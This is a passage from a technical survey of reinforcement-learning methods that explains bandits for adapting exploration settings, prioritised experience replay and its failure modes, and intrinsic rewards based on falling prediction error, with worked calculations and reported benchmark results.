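The error is at least about 23.5 for any window, so the bandit cannot reliably separate arms that differ by less than that. The smallest possible error is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate δ, so it only halves if the arm drifts eight times more slowly.

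Having more arms increases the error because each arm is sampled less often. If a bandit divides its episodes evenly among 32 arms, the best window is about 86 episodes, or fewer than three returns per arm, and the error rises to about 75.

### Sampling by the chance of beating the recent average

Schaul and colleagues point out that their bandit has an easier task than finding the best arm. It only has to spread its choices over all the arms that produce reasonably useful data. It does this by picking each modulation z with a probability proportional to the chance that its payoff f is at least as high as the recent average:

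$$P_t(z) \propto P\left(f_t(z) \ge m_t\right), \qquad m_t = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{t'=t-h}^{t-1} f_{t'}(z_{t'})$$

The average m_t covers the last h episodes, whichever modulations the bandit picked in them. As the returns rise, so does the standard that an arm has to meet. To estimate the chance, the bandit counts successes, meaning episodes in the window whose return was at least m_t:

$$\mu_t(z) = \frac{\tfrac12 + \text{successes of } z \text{ in the window}}{1 + \text{plays of } z \text{ in the window}}$$

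The extra ½ and 1 act as one imaginary play that was half a success, so an arm the bandit has not played recently has a preference of 0.5. An arm with three plays and two successes has (0.5 + 2)/4 = 0.625, and one with three plays and no successes has 0.125. If these are the only three arms, the bandit picks them with probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%.

Because the bandit counts successes, it does not depend on the scale of the scores, which varies widely between Atari games. Before the first reward, every return is zero and equals the average, so every episode counts as a success. All preferences then lie between 0.5 and 1, and the bandit explores broadly.

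In the two-arm example, with a fixed window of 100 episodes, the greedy arm succeeds every time. The exploratory arm keeps failing, but the imaginary play stops its preference from reaching zero, so it still gets about 6% of the episodes. At that rate, the agent would need roughly 800 episodes to find the better route. When it does, a single return of 300 raises the window's average to about 101. Every greedy return of 100 then counts as a failure, and the exploratory arm's share jumps to about 98%. Noise in the greedy arm's returns would make this switch less extreme, but the bandit would still follow up a rare success quickly. If the high return was only luck, five more returns of 80 bring the average back to 100 and the greedy arm recovers.

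### The self-adjusting window

Schaul and colleagues wanted a bandit without settings to tune, so they let the window length h adjust itself. After each episode, the bandit checks how well two windows would have predicted the return. One is the current window and the other is 2% shorter, with a minimum of twice the number of arms, K. The prediction for an arm is its average return in the window, with m_t added as one imaginary return. If L(h) is half the squared error of the prediction and h′ is the shorter window, the relative improvement from shortening is

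$$g = \frac{L(h) - L(h')}{L(h)}$$

and the next window is

$$h_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \max\left(2K,\ (1 - 0.02\,g)\,h_t\right) & \text{if } g > 0 \\ h_t + 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule favours long windows. Dropping the oldest 2% of the data barely changes the prediction, so g is usually small and the window shrinks by only a fraction of an episode, whereas it grows by a whole episode at a time. By a rough calculation for a single arm with a noise of 100 and a drift of 1, growth and shrinkage balance at nearly 200 episodes, about seven times the best length. A long window does less harm if all the arms improve together, because the bandit only has to compare them with each other.

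### Absolute returns and differences

With this window, the bandit retries neglected arms if the payoff is the return, but not if it is the gain. Suppose arm A raises the return by exactly 1 in every episode, and arm B did badly when the bandit tried it early on. If the payoff is the gain, A's payoff is always 1, so any window predicts it perfectly. The window therefore grows by one episode each time, and B's early failures never leave it.

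If the payoff is the return itself, A's payoff keeps rising, so old data predict it badly. The window shrinks until it no longer includes B's failures, the preference for B returns to 0.5, and the bandit tries B again.

Absolute returns are also easier to measure than differences between returns. A harmful setting can lower an agent's return by thousands of points per episode, which a bandit detects after a few plays. If two returns have independent noise with a standard deviation of 100 each, their difference has a standard deviation of about 141, and the gain to be detected may be a single point.

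However, rising returns can give recently played arms a large advantage. Suppose that all arms are equally good and that every return is one point higher than the last. In a window of 100 episodes, the 50 newest returns are above the average and the 50 oldest are below it. An arm whose four plays are all in the newer half has a preference of 0.9, while an arm whose four plays are all in the older half has a preference of 0.1. The bandit plays the second arm again only after its old plays have left the window.

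### One sub-bandit per setting

The Atari agent's 60 modulations combine four values of ε, three repeat probabilities and five levels of optimism. Schaul and colleagues use a separate sub-bandit for each of these three settings, which takes 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 arms in total instead of the 60 that a single bandit would need. Each sub-bandit has its own window and picks its value independently, and all three learn from the return of the same episode.

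Sub-bandits give each arm far more data than a single bandit with one arm per combination. In the noise–lag calculation, the smallest error is about 40 for a sub-bandit with five arms, compared with about 92 for 60 arms with equal shares. The sub-bandits also learned faster than the single bandit on LavaWorld.

But a sub-bandit cannot separate the effect of its own choice on the return from the effects of the other sub-bandits' choices, which adds noise. Its payoffs also shift whenever the others change how often they choose each value. And because the values are chosen independently, the sub-bandits have no direct way to learn that two values work well only together.

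### Sliding-window UCB

UCB can also be made to forget. Sliding-window UCB uses the same formula but counts only the last τ episodes:

$$A_k = \arg\max_a\left[\hat\mu_{k-1}(a,\tau) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log\min(k-1,\tau)}{N_{k-1}(a,\tau)}}\right]$$

Here A_k is the arm for episode k, and the average and the count cover only the window. For Agent57, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues replaced the logarithm with 1 and added a fixed probability of picking an arm at random. The actors pick at random 50% of the time and use a window of 160 episodes, the shortest of the four in the search, though a list of settings in the paper's appendix gives 90. The evaluator, a separate process that measures the agent's score, picks at random 1% of the time and uses a window of 3,600 episodes.

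With β = 1, the bonus is at most one point for any arm played within the window, while many Atari scores are in the thousands. Almost all the exploration of arms must therefore come from the random picks, which give each of the 32 policies two or three episodes per window. If the noise in episode scores is 100 points, noise alone gives the average for a policy picked only at random an error of over 60 points.

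Each actor's bandit also uses only that actor's returns. While one actor plays 160 episodes, the 256 actors together play about 41,000, and the network learns from all of them. The oldest return in an actor's window may therefore come from a much earlier version of the agent. A shared bandit could use much more recent returns, but it would mix returns from actors that take random actions at different rates.

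A long window suits the evaluator better because the evaluator's task is to find the highest-scoring policy, and its episodes don't go into the replay memory.

### Freezing the policies

Laroche and Féraud argue that even bandits that discard or discount old data are not designed for arms that learn. In their setting, the arms are whole learning algorithms, and all of them train on every episode, no matter which one controlled it. Their first method, ESBAS, removes the drift by freezing the policies. It divides training into epochs that double in length, starting with a single episode. The algorithms update their policies only at the start of each epoch, and a fresh UCB bandit then chooses among the frozen policies until the epoch ends.

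Within an epoch the payoffs are stationary, so the usual guarantees for UCB apply. If the algorithms end up at different levels of performance, with a gap of Δ between the best two, the short-sighted regret after T episodes grows no faster than log²(T)/Δ. The drawback is that the agent acts on outdated policies, which it would update only 15 times in 20,000 episodes. Laroche and Féraud had in mind systems that take substantial resources to update, such as dialogue systems. On a simulated negotiation, the method usually came close to the best single algorithm or beat it.

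The second method, SSBAS, lets the learners update continually and uses a sliding window over the most recent half of all episodes. This window keeps growing, which makes sense if learning slows down. In the noise–lag calculation, a window proportional to training time is right if the gap between an arm's payoff and its final value shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes. That rate is common in statistical learning, but an agent can also improve suddenly late in training. If this happened after 10,000 episodes, the window would contain 5,000 episodes from before the change.

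Laroche and Féraud have no convergence proof for SSBAS, but it did well on a small grid where an agent collects four fruits. There, SSBAS chose among four Q-learners with different learning rates. Early on it mostly chose the highest rate, 0.5, which spreads new rewards quickly. Later it moved to 0.01 and finally to 0.001, which average out more of the noise in the rewards. After a million episodes, it took half a step less per episode than the best fixed rate. On the Atari game Q\*bert, it chose among six neural-network agents and reached a better policy than any of them did alone, but Laroche and Féraud ran this only once and warn that the improvement may be due to chance.

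### The Atari experiments of 2019

In their main tests, Schaul and colleagues ran the bandit on the same 15 Atari games where early results had poorly predicted the best fixed setting. They ranked the runs within each game so that games with high scores would not dominate the average. For each of ε, temperature, repeat probability and optimism, the bandit ranked about as high as one of the best fixed values.

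The bandit was most useful when the list of settings included harmful values, such as repeating the previous action 90% of the time. The longer lists usually hurt uniform choice, but the bandit soon stopped picking those values and performed nearly as well as with the short, hand-picked lists. With the short lists, it had no advantage over uniform choice on some games.

Schaul and colleagues also compared the bandit with the self-adjusting window to ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling, using the best settings they could find for each. Both were sometimes significantly worse than uniform choice. They seem to have settled early on modulations that helped at first but not later. The bandit with the self-adjusting window matched or beat all the alternatives on most games. Its window may have been longer than ideal, but it still discarded old results.

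On all 57 games, the bandit with 60 modulations reached a median of 113% of the human score, with an uncertainty of 2 points. A fixed setting of ε = 0.01 with no other form of exploration, the most common choice in earlier research, reached 118%, with an uncertainty of 6 points. Adapting the exploration therefore came close to a good default but did not improve on it. It did so without anyone having to know that default in advance, which would matter more on a new kind of task, where nobody has found one yet. Both scores are far below the median of 1,936% that the original R2D2 reached in the Agent57 comparison.

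Performance dropped substantially when Schaul and colleagues added action biases, which make the agent favour or avoid particular actions regardless of their values. They assume that strong biases made the behaviour too poor under many of the combinations. Sub-bandits cannot easily correct this. If there are five biases and half the values of each are enough to ruin an episode, only one combination in 32 is harmless at the start, so a sub-bandit that picks a good value still gets a bad return almost every time. On the submarine game Seaquest, however, the bandit learned sensible biases from more than 7.5 million possible combinations. It learned to favour moving down over moving up, which fits a game in which the player scores only below the surface.

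### Later methods, from optimism to temperature

The same idea has since been applied in other settings, with mixed results. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a bandit to choose how optimistic an agent's value estimates should be, after finding that the best degree varies between tasks and during training. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this kind of bandit on simulated robots. On the Walker and Ant tasks, moderate pessimism worked best, but the bandit failed to find it. The paper attributes this to the bandit's payoff, the immediate improvement in episodic return, which did not seem to correspond to efficient learning on these tasks. The payoff was also noisy and came only once per episode. A competing method that corrected the estimates after every update learned more consistently.

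*ULTHO* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses UCB to adjust PPO's settings within a single training run, including the learning rate, the batch size and the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly the agent is rewarded for keeping its policy random. One level of the bandit picks which setting to change, and a second picks its value. The payoff is the return that the agent's value network predicts after an update with the chosen value. This is closer to learning progress than episodic return is, because it describes the policy after the update, but the network's predictions can be wrong.

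Unlike Agent57's bandit, ULTHO's keeps the last W payoffs of each arm, however old they are, so an arm that it stops picking keeps its old average. As returns rise, that average falls further behind those of the other arms, and only the UCB bonus can bring the arm back. Even so, ULTHO beat standard PPO on 15 of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark with constantly changing levels. On the full range of levels, its mean normalised score was 56%, against 40% for PPO. Longer windows gave more reliable estimates, but the exact length mattered little. The setting ULTHO changed most often on Procgen was the number of training passes over each batch of data, so the gain may have little to do with exploration. On MiniGrid, where rewards are rare, the basic version did no better than PPO.

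In language-model training, Dang and colleagues use the scores described earlier to choose among ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. Every answer provides a score for all ten, so temperatures that the model has not used recently still get fresh data, and having more arms does not lengthen the lag. In place of a window, the method keeps a running average of each temperature's score:

$$\bar A_s = (1-\alpha)\,\bar A_{s-1} + \alpha A_s$$

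A_s is the score at training step s, and α is the weight of the newest batch. In a long run, the data in this average have a mean age of (1 − α)/α steps. The table shows accuracy after 200 steps, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| α | Average age of the data (steps) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 41.6% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 44.5% |
| 0.10 | 9 | 43.6% |

The middle value did best, as one would expect from a trade-off between noise and lag, but the differences are small. One of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, so a single answer there changes the average across benchmarks by 0.67 points.

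Dang and colleagues got the 44.5% by sampling among the better-scoring temperatures. Always using the temperature with the highest score gave only 40.9%, less than any of the three fixed temperatures they tested. After 20 warm-up steps at a fixed temperature of 1.0, the method favoured temperatures of around 1.3 and gradually moved to lower ones. The best of the simpler baselines, which scored 42.8%, instead raised the temperature from 0.9 to 1.5, so it is hard to draw a general rule about schedules from these results.

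*Look Inward to Explore Outward* later tested the method of Dang and colleagues on two other models and six benchmarks, with less favourable results. The method averaged 28.3% accuracy on the smaller model and 38.8% on the larger one, while a fixed temperature of 1.2 reached 29.4% and 39.6%. As on Atari, adapting the setting did not beat a good fixed value.

*Look Inward to Explore Outward* replaces the bandit with a small network that reads the language model's internal state before each token and decides whether to change the temperature and, if so, to what value. This method reached 30.5% and 40.9%. The network can use a high temperature at an uncertain step and a low one during a calculation, whereas a bandit treats such differences as noise. The temperature network and the language model still affect each other's rewards, so the method updates each in turn while holding the other's recorded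 choices fixed. Both receive the same reward, which depends on whether the final answer is correct. A temperature is therefore rewarded for the answers it helps produce now, not for what the model learns from them.

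## Prioritised replay and temporal-difference error

The Atari agent of Schaul and colleagues combined its bandit with prioritised replay, a method introduced four years earlier in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015). The 2015 team wanted to rank stored steps by expected learning progress, meaning how much the agent, in its current state, could learn from each one. They could not measure this during training, so they used the size of the temporal-difference (TD) error as a proxy. In their test case, progress meant a fall in the error of the value estimates, not a rise in the evaluation policy's return.

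### From a stored step to an update

In its basic form, the TD error of a step from state s to state s′ is

$$\delta = R + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where Q̄ is the target network, an older copy of the value network that the agent refreshes from time to time. The Atari agent of 2015 keeps its last million steps in memory and works as follows:

1. It stores each new step with the highest priority so far, because the TD error is not yet known.
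2. After every four new steps, it draws a batch of 32 stored steps. The probability of drawing step i depends on its priority p_i and an exponent α.
3. It calculates the current TD error of each drawn step.
4. It sets the priority of each drawn step to |δ| plus a small constant. All other steps keep their old priorities.
5. It updates the network, multiplying each TD error by a correction weight w_i.

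The probabilities and weights are

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^\alpha}{\sum_k p_k^\alpha}, \qquad w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where N is the number of stored steps. At α = 0 the agent draws all steps equally often. At α = 0.6, the value that Schaul, Quan and colleagues chose, a step with ten times the error comes up about four times as often. The constant in the fourth step ensures that even a perfectly predicted step can come up again.

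Replaying surprising steps more often distorts the averages that the agent is trying to learn, and the weights correct for this. At β = 1, the product of P(i) and w_i is 1/N for every step, so the average update is the same as under uniform replay. The agent then makes many small updates on a surprising step instead of a few large ones, which disrupts a neural network less. Schaul, Quan and colleagues raised β from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training, arguing that a small bias matters little while everything else is still changing. They also scaled the weights so that the largest was 1. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same two formulas in a method for language models.

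### The Blind Cliffwalk

Schaul, Quan and colleagues motivated the method with a small artificial task, the Blind Cliffwalk. The agent passes through n states in a row. In each state, the right action moves it forward and the wrong one ends the episode. The only reward is 1, given after the last right action. The researchers filled the memory by playing out every possible sequence of actions, so exactly one stored step contains the reward, out of 131,070 when there are 16 states.

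Under uniform replay, the agent draws the rewarded step about once in 131,070 updates. Each draw closes a quarter of the gap between the estimate and the correct value, so it takes 16 draws, or about two million updates, to bring that one value to within 1%. Schaul, Quan and colleagues compared uniform replay with an oracle that always picks the step whose update would most reduce the total error across all values. As the task grew, the oracle needed exponentially fewer updates than uniform replay. Always replaying the step with the largest stored TD error was slower than the oracle but far faster than uniform replay.

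A short calculation shows why TD error can stand in for the oracle. Let e be the correct value minus the current estimate, and let η be the learning rate. An update moves the estimate by ηδ, so the squared error falls by

$$e^2 - (e - \eta\delta)^2 = \eta\delta\,(2e - \eta\delta)$$

If the value of the next state is already correct and nothing is random, the TD error δ equals the true error e. An update with η = 1/4 then reduces the squared error by 7/16 of δ², and the step with the largest TD error is the one the oracle would pick. But TD error measures the disagreement between two estimates, and both can be wrong. Suppose that the correct value is 0.8, the estimate is 0.1, and the next state is wrongly estimated at −0.1. With no reward on this step and a discount factor of 0.94, the TD error is about −0.19, so the update lowers an estimate that is already too low.

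Even the oracle does not maximise learning progress measured by expected return. In the Cliffwalk, the evaluation policy is perfect once the correct action has the higher value in every state, and further updates make the values more accurate without improving the policy. An agent may also have large errors in states it will rarely visit. *Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation* (2021) addresses this by multiplying the TD error by a "need" term, an estimate of how much the state will matter in future.

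The Cliffwalk also leaves out exploration, because the successful episode is in the memory from the start. An agent acting at random in the 16-state version would need about 65,000 episodes on average to produce it. Prioritised replay selects which of the data already collected to learn from, but does not choose the agent's actions.

### The Atari results of 2015

On 49 Atari games, prioritised replay raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106% of the human level and improved the score on 41 games. It also raised the median for Double DQN, a stronger agent, from 111% to 128% over 57 games. The prioritised agent matched the baseline's best median performance after 38% of the training time. These were the best published results at the time. However, they come from one training run per game, and the prioritised agents also used a quarter of the usual learning rate.

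On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hard to find, all five agents in the comparison scored about 0% or 1% of the human level, with or without prioritised replay. Prioritising replay did not help because the agents had no useful experience to replay.

### Noise that looks like something to learn

Suppose that the memory holds two kinds of step. One has a TD error of 0.5 that learning can remove. The other has a reward of +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin, so its correct value is 0 and its error stays near 1 however long the agent trains. At an exponent of 0.6, the agent draws the coin toss 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as often. When the first error has fallen to 0.1, the ratio is 4, and at 0.01 it is 16. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, express the problem as a sum:

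$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = (\text{distance from the correct value})^2 + \text{variance of the target}$$

Learning reduces only the first term. For the coin toss, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.

Replaying a fair coin toss too often mainly wastes updates, because the two results cancel. Lopsided noise can also make the values wrong. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, use a task with two actions. The safe action always pays 2. The risky one pays 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, so it is worth only 1 on average. The rare win has a huge TD error, and prioritised replay draws it far more often than it happened. If priorities are up to date, the estimate Q of the risky action settles where the upward and downward updates balance:

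$$0.01\,(100 - Q)^{k} = 0.99\,Q^{k}, \qquad k = 1 + 0.6\,(1 - \beta)$$

Without correction weights (β = 0), Q is about 5.4, so the agent prefers the wrong action. Q is still 3.3 at β = 0.4 and drops below 2 only when β passes about 0.7. The experiment fits this calculation. All ten prioritised agents eventually chose the safe action as β rose from 0.4 towards 1, but their success rate averaged 61% over training, compared with 98% for uniform replay. On Atari, Schaul, Quan and colleagues clipped rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1, which keeps such outliers small.

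Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof propose a simple fix. The agent draws a step by priority as usual, but then trains on a randomly chosen stored step with the same state and action. It still concentrates on states and actions with large errors, but samples their outcomes in proportion to how often they occurred. They tested this on an icy 8-by-8 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a penalty of 300 for falling into a hole. The table gives success rates over ten runs.

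| | Uniform | Prioritised | Prioritised with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over training | 44% | 15% | 40% |
| End of training | 86% | 62% | 87% |

The repair undoes most of the damage, but the agent ends up performing about as well as it would with uniform replay. In another task, with a safe and a risky route, nine of ten runs with the repair succeeded at the end, compared with six of ten for each of the other two methods. Exact repeats of a state are rare in games with images, so for MinAtar the repair used a separate network to group similar images. When rare large penalties were added to the rewards without changing their average, the repair reduced the resulting losses in four of five games.

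### Priorities that go out of date

An agent refreshes a step's priority only when it replays that step, because recalculating a million TD errors after every update would take too much computation. In the 23-by-23 room, a move made before the first success has a reward of 0 and leads to a tile with a value of 0, so its TD error is 0. Suppose its stored priority is 0.01. Once the agent has found the reward, the value of the next tile may rise to about 0.5, raising the move's true TD error to about 0.5 as well. The stored priority is still 0.01, so with an exponent of 0.6 the agent draws the move about a tenth as often as it would with the correct priority.

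A step's priority can stay out of date for as long as the step remains in memory. In the Atari agent, the average step is replayed eight times before it drops out. A step replayed at a tenth of that rate averages 0.8 replays, so nearly half of such steps leave the memory without being replayed again. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the replay distribution can then become "a historical artifact rather than a current estimate of learning value". The problem is worst just after the agent refreshes its target network, because the targets for all stored steps change at once.

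Schaul, Quan and colleagues suggest two remedies that need little computation. The first is a bonus that grows with the time since a step's last replay. The second is to add a step's error to the priority of the step before it. Learning from a step with a large error changes the value of the state it started in, and hence the target for the previous step. Raising the previous step's priority therefore helps information about a reward spread backwards faster.

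Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, tested the remedy that needs more computation, which is to recalculate every priority at regular intervals. Their task was a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the far end. When the agent estimated the values of a fixed random policy and stored them in a table, fresh priorities helped a little, but only in the simplest version of prioritised replay. They did not help when the agent used a neural network, so out-of-date priorities are probably not the main reason prioritised replay performs worse than hoped in that setting.

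### Errors that spread through a network

Updating a neural network on one state also changes the values of similar states, so repeated updates on the same few steps can distort those values badly. Panahi and colleagues found that, on the chain, all their prioritised methods learned the values faster than uniform replay when using a table. With a small network, the simplest version, which has no correction weights, made the values worse early in training before improving them.

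They suggest that the agent replays the rewarded step so often that the network raises the values of nearby states too far. These values then serve as targets for the states before them, which creates new errors, higher priorities and more replay. Refreshing the target network less often reduced the early rise in error, which supports this explanation. But it also slowed the spread of correct values and left only a minor advantage over uniform replay.

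Continuous control has a related problem. According to *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026), small changes in an action or observation can cause large swings in the value estimate, even for steps the agent has learned well. The TD error then partly measures the network's instability. One method the paper describes, LA3P, therefore trains the value network on steps with large errors and the policy on steps with small errors. The learned replay policy of Zha and colleagues similarly came to favour steps with small errors on HalfCheetah.

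### Reducible loss

Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*, replace the TD error with an estimate of how much of it learning could remove. They calculate the squared TD error twice, once with the current network's estimate and once with the target network's, and use the difference as the priority:

$$p_i = \max\left(L_{\text{current}} - L_{\text{target}},\, 0\right) + \epsilon$$

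For the coin toss, both losses are near 1, so the priority is close to zero. Computing the priority takes only one extra pass through the target network.

The formula doesn't fully measure what its name suggests, though. The idea comes from supervised learning, where the second model has trained on separate data and its loss indicates how well a model can do. Here the second model is an older version of the agent. If the error on a step has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5 since the last refresh, the difference in squared error is 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11, and the step gets the minimum priority although there is plenty left to learn. The priority is high when the current network does worse than its older copy, so the method may work mainly by finding steps that the agent has started to forget.

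Reducible loss still did well in tests. On a 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 2 and one tile with a random reward, ordinary prioritised replay replayed the random tile so often that it failed to solve the task with limited experience. Uniform replay and reducible loss both did better over 50 runs. With the algorithm SAC, reducible loss beat both uniform and ordinary prioritised replay on six of nine simulated control tasks. On three others (HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper), ordinary prioritisation generally made SAC worse, while reducible loss improved it. Reducible loss also beat prioritising by TD error across 24 Atari games, but the runs lasted only two million frames, a hundredth of the usual training.

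Prioritising replay by TD error does not reliably reduce that error. After training on one task with a four-legged robot, the mean TD error was 2.24 with this method, 0.62 with uniform replay and 0.35 with replay prioritised by reducible loss.

### Dividing by the noise

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues estimate the two parts of the error separately. Their network has ten output heads, each of which trains on a random half of the data and predicts quantiles of the return. The spread of the average prediction gives an estimate A of the irreducible noise. The average squared gap between predictions and target, minus A, gives an estimate E of what the agent could still learn. The priority is the information gain from one more sample in a simple statistical model:

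$$p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{E}{A}\right)$$

Dividing by A makes sense because the agent learns less about the average from a noisy sample than from a clean one. If the step with an error of 0.5 has an estimated noise of 0.01, then E is 0.25 and the priority is 1.63. For the coin toss, A is 1, but E is also about 1 because it includes the gap to the reward the agent received, so the priority is 0.35. The learnable step now comes first, as it should, but the coin toss's priority never drops to zero, and the two priorities are equal once the learnable step's error has fallen to 0.1.

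In a test with five arms with the same average reward but increasing noise, this priority worked about as well as the true distance from the average, which a real agent cannot know. Across all 57 Atari games, it gave a higher median score than TD error. An otherwise identical network with TD-error priorities also did worse, so the extra heads do not explain the gain. Training took about 162 hours, compared with 150 for ordinary prioritised replay. But there were only three runs per game. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, the priority exponent and one other setting for their own method, which may account for some of the difference.

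### How often prioritisation beats uniform replay

Noise may not be the main problem either. Panahi and colleagues tested a priority based on the expected TD error, which a second estimator learns by averaging the errors for similar states and actions. For the coin toss, this average is zero. The method resisted noise better than the simplest version of prioritised replay, but with neural networks it did not outperform uniform replay.

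The study also found that learning values faster did not lead to better behaviour. When the agent used a table of values to learn to reach the end of the chain, uniform replay did as well as the full 2015 method and better than the simpler prioritised versions. With neural networks, the differences were too small to distinguish over 50 runs. On four standard control problems, with 100 runs each, no prioritised method learned faster than uniform replay, though prioritising by expected TD error made performance steadier on one of them, a grid with a cliff. The tasks and networks were tiny compared with those used for Atari, but with so many runs, the study is unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

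*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) is a more favourable case. It compares priorities from TD errors with those from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. The table shows success rates after a million steps, over five runs, on a maze with a locked door and a continuous control task.

| Priority | DoorKey maze | Scene-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform) | 20% | 44% |
| TD error | 76% | 62% |
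| Vision-language model | 100% | 88% |
| Both multiplied | 100% | 94% |

TD error helped a great deal here, although a judgement from outside the agent helped more. Rare rewards alone don't seem to explain why prioritisation helped, because the chain of Panahi and colleagues also has a single distant reward. The benefit seems to depend on the task, the network and the learning algorithm in ways that nobody can yet predict reliably.

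### Replay counts as a signal for exploration

Schaul, Quan and colleagues also proposed using replay to guide exploration. They take the number of times a step is replayed before it leaves the memory, which varies widely, as a rough sign of how useful the step was. An algorithm could choose an exploration setting, such as ε or the temperature, for each episode, count how often the agent later replays the resulting steps, and shift towards the settings whose data it replays most. Unlike episodic return, this count depends on what the agent currently gets wrong, and a failed episode can have a high count if it was surprising.

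The replay count would inherit the faults of TD error, which do more harm in a bandit's reward than in replay. A noisy step in memory wastes some updates, but a bandit rewarded for replay counts would send the agent back to the coin toss to collect more noisy steps. The final count also arrives late, because a step stays in memory for about 400 Atari episodes. And because the agent draws a fixed number of steps per update, the average count stays at eight whether it is learning quickly or not at all. The bandit can therefore use replay counts to compare modulations, but not to tell whether any of them still produces learning progress. A corrected priority such as the information gain would reduce the effect of noise, but the delay and the fixed average would remain.

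## Signals built from changes in error, return or parameters

A large error is no reason to collect more data if learning cannot reduce it, as with the coin toss. One remedy is to measure how much the error changes instead of how large it is. Researchers have also measured changes in returns and in the agent's parameters.

### Falling prediction error

Suppose the 23-by-23 room contains a television showing static as well as the wall of regularly blinking lights. Even the best prediction of the static has an average squared error of 1. The error on the lights starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.05 with each visit. Under Schmidhuber's 1990 design, which rewards error, the agent watches the static forever. Under the 1991 design, which rewards a fall in error, the agent receives 0.05 per visit to the lights and, on average, nothing for watching the static. After ten visits the error on the lights reaches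 zero, so the agent no longer receives a reward for watching them either.

Comparing the error on a single observation before and after learning from it gives a false signal of progress on random static. A model that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new frame cuts its squared error on that frame by 19%, although the next frame is as hard to predict as ever. Scoring a language model on the answers it has just trained on leads to the same mistake.

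Oudeyer and colleagues compared errors from different visits instead. Their robot divides its situations and actions into regions and keeps a separate record of errors for each. If e_k is the error on the k-th visit to a region, the progress there is

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e_{k-\tau-j} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e_{k-j}$$

which is the average of n older errors minus the average of the n latest ones, with the two windows τ visits apart. The robot needs regions because its errors also change when it moves. Without them, turning from the static to a blank wall would look like a fall in error from 1 to 0, and the robot could earn this reward again and again by turning back and forth. Large regions bring this problem back, while small ones need many visits in total before all their windows are full.

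### Learning Progress Monitoring

With camera images, almost every observation is new, so it is hard to keep a record for each region. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a neural network in place of the records. Their method is called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), although what it monitors is a fall in prediction error. It has two networks:

- The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation o_t and the action a_t.
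- The error model g takes the same inputs and predicts how large the dynamics model's error was before its last update.

The bonus for a step is the expected old error minus the actual new one:

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \log(\text{mean squared error of the current prediction})$$

The agent adds this bonus, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the reward from the environment. The error model learns from a queue of recent errors, and the bonus is zero until the queue is full.

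Because errors are expressed as logarithms, the bonus depends on the proportion by which an error has fallen. Halving an error gives a bonus of 0.69, whether it falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.0002 to 0.0001, so the agent can gain as much by improving a good prediction as a bad one. On static, the error model learns the average error, so the bonus varies around an average of zero.

A simpler design would keep the old dynamics model and run it on the same observation as the new one. Hou and colleagues object that this comparison can be negative even when the data were informative, and they prove that using the old model's expected error avoids this under their assumptions. But with an old copy, both models would be tested on the same frame of static, so most of the noise would cancel, as it does when two policies are compared using the same random numbers.

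They also prove that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, which measures how far the data shift a Bayesian learner's beliefs about the environment, and that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They describe the bonus as a monotone indicator of information gain, but the lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger bonus means a larger information gain. An observation with a bonus of 10 could be less informative than one with a bonus of 5.

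In the first noise test, one handwritten digit always leads to the same image and another leads to a random one. The LPM bonus was similar for both from the start and reached zero after about 150 steps. AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and gave the random images a larger bonus until then.

The second test was a 3D maze with 2,176 states to visit and no reward except the bonus. With a wall of random pixels in the middle room, LPM visited 1,434 states, the most of any method over ten runs. It also visited the most, 1,340, when a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever the agent stood idle. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states visited slightly more than LPM, 1,276 states to about 1,269. The pixel wall is a fairly easy test because the bonus uses the average error over each image, and independent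 errors in thousands of pixels nearly cancel. The photographs are harder because their errors can vary a lot from one image to the next.

In a third test, an agent drives a car between two hills. In the noisy version, the agent can also freeze the car and receive a random observation. The table shows the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that the agent visited, over five runs.

| Source of the bonus | Without noise | With noise |
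|---|---|---|
| LPM | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Distance from earlier states | 82% | 54% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 91% | 13% |

Adding noise reduced LPM's exploration less than that of the other methods, but LPM explored less than several of them when there was no noise. Its lead over model disagreement is uncertain because its results with noise had a standard deviation of 15 points.

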